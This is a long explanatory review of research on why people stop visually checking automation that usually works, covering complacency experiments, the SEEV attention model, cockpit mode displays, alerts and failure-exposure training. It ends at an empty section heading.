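# Interventions to restore visual sampling of automated systems

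## Why do people stop looking at automation that works?

Visual sampling is how often, for how long and in what order a person looks at the sources of information they have to check. People who supervise automation, such as a pilot with the autopilot on, an operator in a control room or a driver whose car steers itself, have to look often enough to catch automation failures. An automation failure is an event that the automation should have handled or reported but did not, or that it handled wrongly. People tend to look less as the automation goes on working. Designers, trainers and regulators have tried to get them to look more with new displays, practice with failures, lessons in how experts scan, periods of manual work, reminders, and cameras that check where a driver is looking.

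In a simulator study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had 20 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 in cruise with the automatic flight system in the wrong vertical mode. The mode label read VNAV ALT instead of VNAV PTH, which meant the airplane would not start down at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the system was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong label and did nothing about it, according to Mumaw and Billman in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. Many of the pilots whose airplane failed to descend said they were surprised.

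Poor monitoring of automation is usually called complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). This state of mind is hard to observe. It is easier to test a behavioral definition, under which a complacent person checks an automated system less than its real chance of failure warrants.

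In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley attribute both monitoring failures and biased decisions to overreliance on automation. The resulting mistakes are called omission errors when a person misses a problem because the automation did not signal it, and commission errors when a person follows an automated recommendation that is wrong.

Silent failures seem harder to catch. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least put something on the screen to check. Commission errors are common too, though the rate varies a lot. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated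 life-support system with a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another.

### The 1993 experiment

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with a total of 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the procedure and the first results, from 24 adults.

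The test setting was the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation from NASA's Langley Research Center that shows several tasks at once in separate windows on one screen. In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target centered. In another, the participant pumps fuel from supply tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. A third has four temperature and pressure gauges whose pointers wobble around the middle of the scale. Occasionally a pointer shifts away from the middle, which counts as a malfunction.

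In this experiment, participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The researchers told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, since the gauges were automated, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

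For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 of the 16 malfunctions caught in every ten-minute block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Everyone worked through twelve blocks, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last two.

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of its failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the automation shut down completely, the constant group improved but still did not reach the level of the others. The 1993 paper likewise reports that the difference began at about 20 minutes.

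Within the constant group, there was no significant difference between people whose automation missed seven faults in every block and people whose automation missed two, so the variable group's advantage cannot have come from having more failures to practice on. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a view of a device when they first encounter it. That view hardens each time the device behaves the same way, so automation that keeps changing gives it less chance to harden.

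The automation in the experiment missed one fault in eight, which no airline would accept. The argument that the effect carries over to systems above 99% reliability was an extrapolation. The researchers also scored key presses, so they had to infer from the faults people missed that they had looked less at the gauges.

### Competing tasks and practice

Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. They and most later researchers attribute the failures people miss when they have other tasks to competition for attention. A tracking target drifts visibly as soon as a person neglects it, and a fuel tank runs low, but the automated gauges usually return to normal without help. People therefore look less at the gauges, because neglecting them seems to do the least harm. When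 they have nothing else to do, they have no reason to look less.

The variable group, though, caught more failures while tracking and managing fuel just as well as the constant group. At least in this simulation, people could apparently have checked the gauges more without doing worse on the other tasks.

Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the main reason crews lost track of their situation, and they most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category. An earlier example of failed monitoring is the Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in December 1972. Its crew did not notice that the autopilot had accidentally disengaged, and then missed a low-altitude alert (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009, *Identifying Black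 Swans in NextGen*).

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* casts some doubt on whether complacency is the right word for this behavior. The model compares ways of dividing attention among the tasks of a flight simulation and finds the most efficient, which was the same whatever the reliability of the automation. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation sampled less efficiently than they could have, but they improved with time. Complacent people should have become less efficient. The objection is serious, particularly because participants in the 1992 study were told to concentrate elsewhere and each fault lasted only ten seconds, so even a fairly diligent person could miss some. A missed failure proves complacency only if the person looked less than the situation required, and the required amount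 has to be calculated.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. A likely reason is that ordinary practice with a reliable system includes too few failures to teach people to expect them. A pilot who has checked a mode label a thousand times and found it right has correctly learned that the next check will probably be uneventful too. Failure exposure adds the missing experience by letting people encounter automation failures in training or at work.

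### Four influences on where the eyes go

The model of visual attention that researchers use most often here is SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates a pilot at work. The model estimates the probability that a person will attend to an area of interest, such as one instrument or one window:

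P(area) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters stand for properties of the display or the surroundings. The small letters are weights for how strongly each property guides the person's attention.

Salience (S) is how strongly an event attracts the eye. The NASA software rates it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes to a new point, and it is the only term that is subtracted. The software divides the angle between the current and new points of gaze by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) reflects how often something changes at that place. A pilot in turbulence expects the horizon line to move and watches it closely, but an altimeter that unwinds at a steady rate in a controlled descent scores zero because its changes are predictable.

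Value (V) is the importance of what the person could learn by looking at an area, or the consequences of missing it. The analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task, then adds the results. Suppose avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. If the front window has a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding a collision and 0.1 to holding speed and heading, its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display doesn't help the pilot spot other aircraft, and its value is only 0.08.

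In the 1993 experiment, nearly all of these factors discouraged people from looking at the gauges. A failure set off no light, so salience was low. The automation handled most faults, so people who checked the gauges seldom found anything to do. The instructions placed more value on the other tasks. The exception was effort, which was low because everything was on one small screen.

This kind of model describes ordinary scanning very well. In *Attentional models multitask pilot performance using advanced display technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues fitted a forerunner of SEEV to the eye movements of 12 instrument-rated pilots in a simulator, and it accounted for 94% of the variance. Predicting what people will fail to notice is harder. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues extended SEEV to unexpected events and compared its predictions with miss rates pooled from 25 simulator studies. The correlation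 was a respectable 0.73, but that leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained.

In the pooled data, pilots missed 48% of events that came as a complete surprise and 29% of events that followed an earlier failure in the same experiment. The whole improvement came from events outside the window, where misses fell from 50% to 23%. Pilots missed 41% of events on the cockpit instruments in both cases. The 50% may be somewhat inflated, because many of those studies used a display that drew the pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. Still, it seems that people can learn to expect failures without getting better at spotting a fault on a panel.

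Each type of intervention works on one or two of the four terms:

| Measure | Term | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned display | Effort, salience | Puts the information closer to where the person already looks, or makes a change stand out |
| Failure exposure | Expectancy | Gives the person reason to think that a check may turn up a fault |
| Training in expert scan patterns | Expectancy, value | Teaches which sources change, which ones matter, and when |
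| Adaptive task allocation (moving a task between person and machine during work) | Value | Makes the person need the instruments again for a while |
| Attention reminder | Salience | Adds a light, sound or vibration that calls the eyes back |
| Driver monitoring system | Value | Attaches a cost, such as a warning, to looking away |

Unlike the other interventions, reminders and driver monitoring can make drivers look at the road without changing what they expect to find there. A driver may learn to look up in order to stop the beeping.

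### From looking to acting

To catch a failure, a person has to look in time, notice the failure, understand that it calls for action, and act. Wickens and colleagues divide this process into noticing, diagnosing and responding, while Mumaw and Billman divide it into fixation, awareness, understanding, projection and action. In each version, an intervention can fix the first step without fixing the later ones. The nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode label completed the first step, but they may not have registered what the label said, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode does at the top of a descent.

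Manzey and colleagues found similar variety among people who follow wrong advice. Some do not check all the data that would expose the error. Others notice the contradiction but follow the advice anyway, or look at the contradictory data without taking it in. In the earlier life-support studies, only a minority of those who had checked everything still accepted a wrong diagnosis, so most of the errors there began with incomplete checking. More checking would have helped many of those people, but not the rest.

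Partial automation has put ordinary drivers in the same position as these operators. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in when needed, possibly with no warning. The standards body SAE calls this Level 2 automation. If the lane markings fade and the car begins to drift, the driver has to be looking ahead before the car leaves the lane, see the drift, realize that the car won't correct it, and steer. A driver who is watching the road may still fail at one of the later steps, and on test tracks some drivers have crashed into obstacles they were looking at.

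Much of the evidence on the first link comes from eye trackers, which record where the eyes point, in what order and for how long. The basic unit is the fixation, a pause of the eye on one point. A glance is longer and lasts from when the eyes enter an area until they leave it. Researchers use these records to calculate the share of time a person spends looking at each instrument, or how long an instrument goes without a look. The records do not show what the person took in. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot may be thinking about a vacation or a radio call while looking at a display, and that peripheral vision can pick up movement without a fixation. People also overlook things in plain view. Before the Spanair 5022 accident, a visual check of the flaps failed to reveal that the setting was wrong for take-off. Mumaw and Billman therefore suggest that the best evidence of awareness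 may be the right control action, since a pilot who corrects the mode has very probably completed every earlier step.

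## Does moving or highlighting the automated display help?

Designers can reduce the effort of checking an automated display by moving it, or make changes on it more salient with a box, a flash or a color. The SEEV model predicts that people will look at the display more often in both cases. Both measures appeal largely because they don't require people to remember anything or try harder.

### Moving the gauges to the center

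In the early complacency experiments, the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the automated gauges were at the edge. People may have missed failures simply because the gauges were out of the way. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested this by putting the gauges in the center. Twelve nonpilots did the same three tasks. For six of them, the automation had a constant reliability of 87.5%, and for the other six, its reliability alternated as in the 1993 experiment. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions over two days, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

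As before, people monitored inefficiently only when the automation's reliability was constant, and nothing suggested that those who monitored well were neglecting their other tasks. Singh and colleagues concluded that placing the automated display centrally cannot prevent these monitoring failures.

With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. All 12 participants had the gauges in the center of the screen, so any comparison with gauges at the edge depends on earlier experiments. But the gauges' position can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the groups differed only in the automation's pattern of reliability.

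The display was also already close, and bringing a gauge 15 degrees closer reduces effort by only about 0.17 on SEEV's 0-to-1 scale. Moving a display might matter more in a large control room, where an operator has to turn around or walk to a panel.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports another experiment, in which 11 pilots did tracking, systems monitoring and target acquisition. When the computer took over the targeting, the researchers moved the targeting display close to the systems-monitoring display (which had a similar function), far from it, or to a neutral position. Pilots tracked more accurately and responded faster when the targeting was automated, but the results did not confirm the researchers' expectation that pilots would perform better and report less workload with the two displays close together.

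### Mode labels in the cockpit

Airliners offer a more realistic test. The flight mode annunciator is a row of short text labels showing how the autothrottle and autopilot are controlling speed, direction and altitude. It is at the top of the primary flight display, right above the airspeed, attitude and altitude readings. If being close to those readings were enough to draw pilots' attention, they would check the annunciator often.

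*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviewed 20 eye-tracking studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Five had data on how pilots monitor automation, including a 2007 Boeing 747 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens. Pilots in that study looked at the primary flight display 31% of the time, more than at anything else, but at its mode labels only 2.5% of the time. Their glances at the labels averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the display's other instruments.

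The researchers also planted mode labels that were wrong for the phase of flight. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the other pilot (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now*). Two of the planted changes were to the pitch mode, which governs climb and descent, and one was to the autothrottle mode. According to Sarter, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the labels each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the mode was inappropriate.

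A better position or a brighter box could have drawn the attention of the eight to ten pilots who did not look at the planted labels, but judging by the pilots who did look, hardly any of them would have caught the problem. The test was somewhat unfair, though, because the planted labels did not change how the airplane flew. Pilots who relied on airspeed and altitude saw a normal flight and had little reason to be concerned. The VNAV ALT mode in the same study did have consequences, and nine pilots also looked at that label without acting.

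Other studies in Sarter's review suggest that pilots check the labels more often in some conditions. Dill and Young recorded ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator. The pilot at the controls looked at the labels once every 9.5 seconds, and the pilot monitoring looked once every 4.1 seconds. At least one of them was looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight. Approaches are busy and involve many mode changes, so these figures are not directly comparable with an average over a whole flight. In an Airbus A340 simulator, Huettig and colleagues found that the pilot at the controls looked at the labels 4.7% of the time, but they studied only four crews.

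Björklund and colleagues recorded whether professional pilots looked at the mode labels after each mode change. The pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays, and the automation changed mode 418 times over 12 flights. Pilots looked at the labels within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked the remaining 40%. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the pilot or the automation had started the change, so pilots apparently did not look more after changes they had not started themselves, when they had more to learn.

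One reason may be that interpreting the labels takes more work than looking at them. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Boeing 777 pilot finds out which system is controlling airspeed. The pilot reads the autothrottle label and works out whether that mode controls speed, since the autothrottle can be engaged without doing so. If it does not, the pilot reads the pitch label and works out whether the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose. Then the pilot checks that the autopilot is on. An airspeed reading is much easier to use than these labels.

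The short glances fit this explanation, but they could also mean the labels are so easy to read that 0.40 seconds is enough. A small experiment by Diez and colleagues, also in Sarter's review, makes the first explanation more likely. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position well. They could often say that some mode was engaged but not which one. There was a trend toward looking 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the indications they recalled correctly.

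Li and colleagues tried to reduce how much pilots had to read by putting a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading value affected by a mode change, so the signal appeared on a number pilots already watched. Twenty participants, with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flight experience, saw a recorded approach to London Gatwick with unexpected mode changes. The researchers drew the borders onto the same recording, so the old and new displays differed only in the borders. With the borders, participants made more and shorter fixations and reported less mental demand.

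Li and colleagues conclude that the borders improved awareness and helped pilots identify modes faster and more accurately. These results are promising, but they infer the improved awareness partly from the larger number of fixations, and the pilots were watching a recording, so they had nothing to fly and no failure to correct. The experiment is stronger evidence that the borders change how people look at the display than that they help pilots catch failures while flying.

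Boeing has considered a more radical redesign that would cut the number of thrust, lateral and vertical modes from about 25 on a typical airliner to seven (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Autoflight Audit*). The labels would describe the flight path directly, in words such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN. This would address the problem of the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, since pilots are more likely to understand a label in under half a second if it needs no memorized rules.

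### Why a green box is easy to miss

Boeing's existing displays highlight a mode change by briefly showing a green box around the new label. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who found that 30–40% of these changes still go undetected. FAA guidance recommends an attention-getting feature, such as boxing and flashing, when an armed mode becomes active, and gives ten seconds as an example of a suitable duration. Björklund and colleagues found that pilots looked at fewer than half of mode changes within ten seconds.

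When pilots miss a mode change, the airplane can stray far from its intended path. In a December 2007 report that Rosenkrans cites, the captain of a Boeing 737-700 was turning to an assigned heading when the airplane hit the wake of another aircraft. The roll mode changed from heading select to control wheel steering, in which the airplane no longer turned to the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller intervened, when the airplane was about 70 degrees off course. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

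How well a box attracts the eye when it suddenly appears depends on its surroundings. Peripheral vision is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness, which should help, but the numbers and scales on a primary flight display move all the time, and many of them are the same color as the box. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes an experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter in which people detected significantly fewer signals when these appeared among moving objects of a similar color. A green box that is obvious on a blank test screen may therefore be hard to notice in flight.

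In a further study, published in 2004, Nikolic, Orr and Sarter varied the clutter, layout and salience of a display on which people had to notice simulated mode changes. Wickens and colleagues used the data to tune their model of noticing, which fitted best when the simulated eye made two fixations a second and any change not fixated within 7.5 seconds counted as missed. The model's predictions then correlated above 0.95 with the observed miss rates and noticing times. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it gave the best fit. Still, the limit suggests that people who don't notice a highlight early won't notice it later, so leaving the box on for longer may not help much.

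### Signals for peripheral vision and touch

If pilots don't reliably look at a small label, designers can try to make mode changes visible wherever pilots are looking. In *Peripheral visual feedback*, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) compared the standard mode labels with a more salient version of the labels and with a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator and had to report mode changes they had not commanded, along with other events such as traffic.

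With both new displays, pilots detected more of the changes and responded faster. The displays interfered with the other visual tasks no more than the standard labels did. The color of the signal also gave pilots some information about the type of change. According to Sarter, pilots misidentified only one of the 576 changes presented on these displays, though they still missed a considerable number.

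Vibration worked better. Sklar and Sarter fitted pilots with vibrating devices that buzzed on the inner or outer side of the wrist, depending on the type of mode change. Pilots caught nearly all of the changes, even when managing the automation kept them very busy, and misinterpreted seven out of 168. Touch has an advantage here because pilots can feel a buzz wherever they are looking and however busy the display is.

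These are probably the best detection results of any display change covered here. However, the pilots knew that mode changes were coming and had been told to report them, so pilots might do worse after hours of uneventful flying. The results also do not show that pilots looked at the mode labels more often. The signal made looking less necessary, which is not the same as restoring visual sampling.

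### Head-up displays

A head-up display superimposes flight information on the outside view, using a transparent screen in front of the pilot's eyes, so the pilot can read the airspeed while facing the runway. This removes almost all of the distance between the instruments and the scene, and pilots fly more precisely with it. If distance were the main reason pilots miss events, they should also notice more outside when using the display.

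Pilots notice fewer unexpected events outside the window when they use a head-up display. Fischer, Haines and Price reported in 1980 that pilots with the display were more likely to miss another aircraft unexpectedly entering the runway, although they did no statistical test. Wickens and colleagues later found the same effect in their pooled simulator data, where pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. For events on the cockpit instruments, the rates were 46% and 51%, and the difference was not significant.

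The head-up display's effect also depended on how surprising the event was. With the display, pilots missed 40% of events that followed an earlier failure in the same experiment, compared with 28% without it. They missed 37% of complete surprises with the display and 48% without it, but this difference was not significant, and the device that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit probably also inflated the 48%. The evidence that head-up displays make pilots miss more events is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

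An eye tracker would show most of these pilots facing the runway. The misses probably occur because the bright symbols stay still while the scene behind them moves, so people see two separate layers and attend to one at a time. They have to shift their attention between the layers even though they don't have to move their eyes. Superimposing an automated display on a manual task could create the same problem in a control room or a car.

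A highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through, draws pilots' eyes down. Pilots with this display missed 55% of completely surprising events outside, compared with 33% for pilots without it. This seems to happen because the display is such a good guide to the route. When pilots look at one display more, they look elsewhere less, so a designer who measures gaze only on the new display will count it a success even if pilots have stopped looking out of the window.

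### Failures that no signal reports

A defender of highlights could argue that sampling hardly matters if the signals are good enough. Pilots with vibrating wristbands caught nearly every mode change, so perhaps people should wait for the vibration instead of checking labels. For faults that equipment can detect reliably, it seems right to judge by results, and an alert is a better safeguard than asking someone to watch a label for hours.

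Rosenkrans describes a February 2007 incident in which a DC-9 first officer, cleaning the controls with a wet wipe, accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Neither pilot noticed the slow climb in light turbulence. The altitude alert went off 250 feet above the assigned altitude, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and descended. The alert worked because it depended on the airplane's altitude, not on a pilot noticing the mode. A US industry safety team has recommended that new designs include a similar alert for whenever the selected mode conflicts with the airplane's energy state (its combination of speed and altitude).

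But equipment can report a failure only if someone anticipated it. In the 1993 experiment, a better red light would not have helped with the faults that the automation missed. In one failure in the 747 study, the glide slope (the signal that guides the descent to the runway) and its marker disappeared from the display during the approach, so there was nothing left to put a box around. Mumaw's slides call this "failure by loss of indication."

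A more sensitive alert misses fewer failures but gives more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes how high false alarm rates lead people to ignore automated advice, and how the problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 monitoring periods, and an alert catches 99% of failures but also goes off in 1% of normal periods. In 100,000 periods, it will correctly report 99 failures and give 999 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven is real.

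One partial remedy is an alarm that indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Sarter reports that under high workload, such alarms are better than simple on-off alarms at helping people decide when to interrupt what they are doing. They still cover only failures that the equipment can detect. A dependable alarm may even make undetected failures harder to catch, because people learn that it goes off when something is wrong and have less reason to look while it is silent.

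In an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, which Sarter describes in the 2024 review, six crews of Airbus A320 pilots flew a simulator in which the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings slowly drifted apart. The researchers had not told them about the fault. Crews who spent more time cross-checking the other pilot's display discovered it sooner. This is only a correlation from six crews, and more careful pilots may be better at both cross-checking and finding faults. A designer could also add an alert that compares the two readings, but only after thinking of this failure.

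## Does experiencing failures in training make people check more?

Trainers expose people to automation failures to give them a reason to cross-check a system they have otherwise only seen working. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this in experiments using a simulation that records every check a person makes.

### Counting checks without an eye tracker

The simulation, AutoCAMS, models the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep cabin conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within target ranges until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The operator chooses a repair order from a menu and controls the faulty subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair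 does not work.

Operators can check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes, but the simulation hides each reading until they click on it, and hides it again after ten seconds. They also have to divide their attention between this and two small tasks, recording one of the readings every minute and clicking on a connection symbol as soon as it appears.

Each check in AutoCAMS takes a click, so the computer's log shows exactly which readings a person opened and when. In one respect this is a better measure than gaze, because people seldom click on a tank while their mind is elsewhere. But clicking takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, so people may check less in AutoCAMS than in a control room where the readings are always visible. AutoCAMS users also can't notice a moving pointer in their peripheral vision. Like an eye tracker, the log can't show whether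 people took in what they saw.

The Berlin researchers measure checking in two situations. While the aid is silent, they count how many readings a person opens per minute, since a person who opens few is likely to make omission errors. After an alarm, they look at the readings needed to test the aid's diagnosis and calculate what share of them the person opens before sending the repair order. A person who skips these readings risks a commission error.

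People sometimes check less because they have become more efficient. This was mostly true in an AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Students who worked with an aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened more than 90% of the ones they needed to be sure of a diagnosis. Complex faults, however, could be confirmed only by intervening in the system and watching what happened, and students with the most highly automated aid often skipped that step.

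### Warnings and experience

In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared people who had experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training with people who had only heard that failures might occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, though still not completely. Only about five participants (21%) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, too few to judge with much confidence whether the training also prevented errors.

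Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the effect of missed alarms. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. On the first day, the students practiced finding and managing faults by hand. On the second, they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred, then worked with it for another 100 minutes.

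The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for one group, but raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for the other. The students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so students in the second group must have known by the end of training that the aid had missed something.

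In the test session, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth. It handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. Bahner and colleagues counted an unannounced fault as missed if the student did not respond before a reading passed the outer limit of its range.

| | Experienced missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
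| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Students who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent than those who had not, and this did not decline over the first nine faults. Judging from the percentages, only 2 of the 11 students with this experience missed the first unannounced fault, compared with 8 of the 10 without it. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but its true size is very uncertain because each student accounts for about ten percentage points.

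The gap between the warned students and those with failure training had nearly closed by the second unannounced fault. This fault was probably not much easier to spot, because the students with failure training missed it just as often as the first. It seems more likely that the warned students learned from missing the first fault, and that this one real failure had much the same effect as the training. The training was still valuable, since in some jobs the first missed fault could kill someone. Where failures are frequent and mild, people may learn the same lesson at work without the training.

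Students who caught the first unannounced fault had not opened significantly more readings than students who missed it. If the training worked by making people check more, those who checked more should have caught more. With only about 20 students, such a link could easily have gone undetected, and a count of clicks does not show whether someone opened the right reading at the right moment. But the failure training may also have helped students recognize the signs of a fault more quickly, because they had already dealt with two unannounced faults and received feedback on them. The experiment does not show how much of the training's effect came from this skill and how much from students expecting failures more.

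The results suggest that a warning alone does little. Everyone had received one, and 80% of the students who received nothing else missed the first unannounced fault. There was no group without a warning, so it may still have helped a little. The similar warning in the 1993 complacency experiment did not keep people from missing failures either. This sort of warning doesn't tell people how often the automation fails or what a failure looks like, so it gives them little basis for deciding how often to check.

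*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which covers both omission and commission errors. That seems too pessimistic for omission errors, at least if "prevent" means "reduce," but the commission errors in this experiment fit the conclusion much better.

### People distrust the part that failed

Before the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, it had failed to report two faults for the warned students and four for the others. All 23 students therefore had good evidence that it was unreliable, but 17 still followed the diagnosis.

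The students apparently judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately. Those with failure training had learned that silence did not mean all was well, and they checked more while the aid was silent. After an alarm, they were no more careful than the other students.

For diagnoses, unlike alarms, checking was clearly related to catching the failure. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it had not checked fully, but about 20% (three or four people) had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

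An earlier experiment produced the opposite pattern. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues, the trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not open more readings while the aid was silent. The finding about readings came from an exploratory analysis, and the 2008 experiment was partly meant to test whether failures would again affect only how people checked the function that had failed. They did, which conflicts with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function spread to others.

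It is reasonable for people to be this specific. An alarm that misses leaks may still come with accurate diagnoses, and people who turned against the whole system after one missed alarm would lose a lot of useful help. But this gives trainers more to cover, and Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of each automated function. In an airliner, that could mean failures of the altitude alert, the autothrottle and each of the main autopilot modes, among others. Trainers can stage only the failures they have thought of, which is the same limitation alerts have. An unforeseen fault may well occur in a function that trainees have only seen working.

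### The first failure and the second

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a larger sample to study the effect of a single failure. Their 88 engineering students practiced for about four hours on one day and had to pass a 45-minute test on another to take part. The aid did more than in the earlier experiments, because once the operator confirmed a diagnosis, it also carried out the repair and controlled the subsystem in the meantime. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to always check a diagnosis before confirming it.

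The aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half of the students and was correct from the start for the other half. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one that ended the session. The researchers had told all the students to expect five 30-minute blocks, so they could not guess when the session was about to end.

Of the 44 students who had not seen a failure before, nine (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had seen one at the beginning. The difference is statistically significant, but by the same test it would not have been if one more student in the second group had made the error.

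Reichenbach and colleagues expected people to become more careless the longer the aid worked properly, but the number of correct diagnoses before the failure made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. This difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a longer run of correct diagnoses makes the first failure more dangerous, at least over two hours.

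The students who experienced an early failure also checked more. In the two-hour sessions, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen a failure. This gap seems small for explaining a much larger difference in errors. A few students may have skipped a lot of checks, which the average would not show, or the early failure may have made students pay more attention to the readings they opened.

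The students' recall fits the second explanation. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

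Failure exposure seemed to reduce commission errors in the 2010 experiment, but it did not in the experiment with missed alarms. The obvious difference is that the 2010 students experienced a wrong diagnosis and then had to catch another one. These results are what one would expect if people learn to distrust only the function that failed.

### How long the effect lasts

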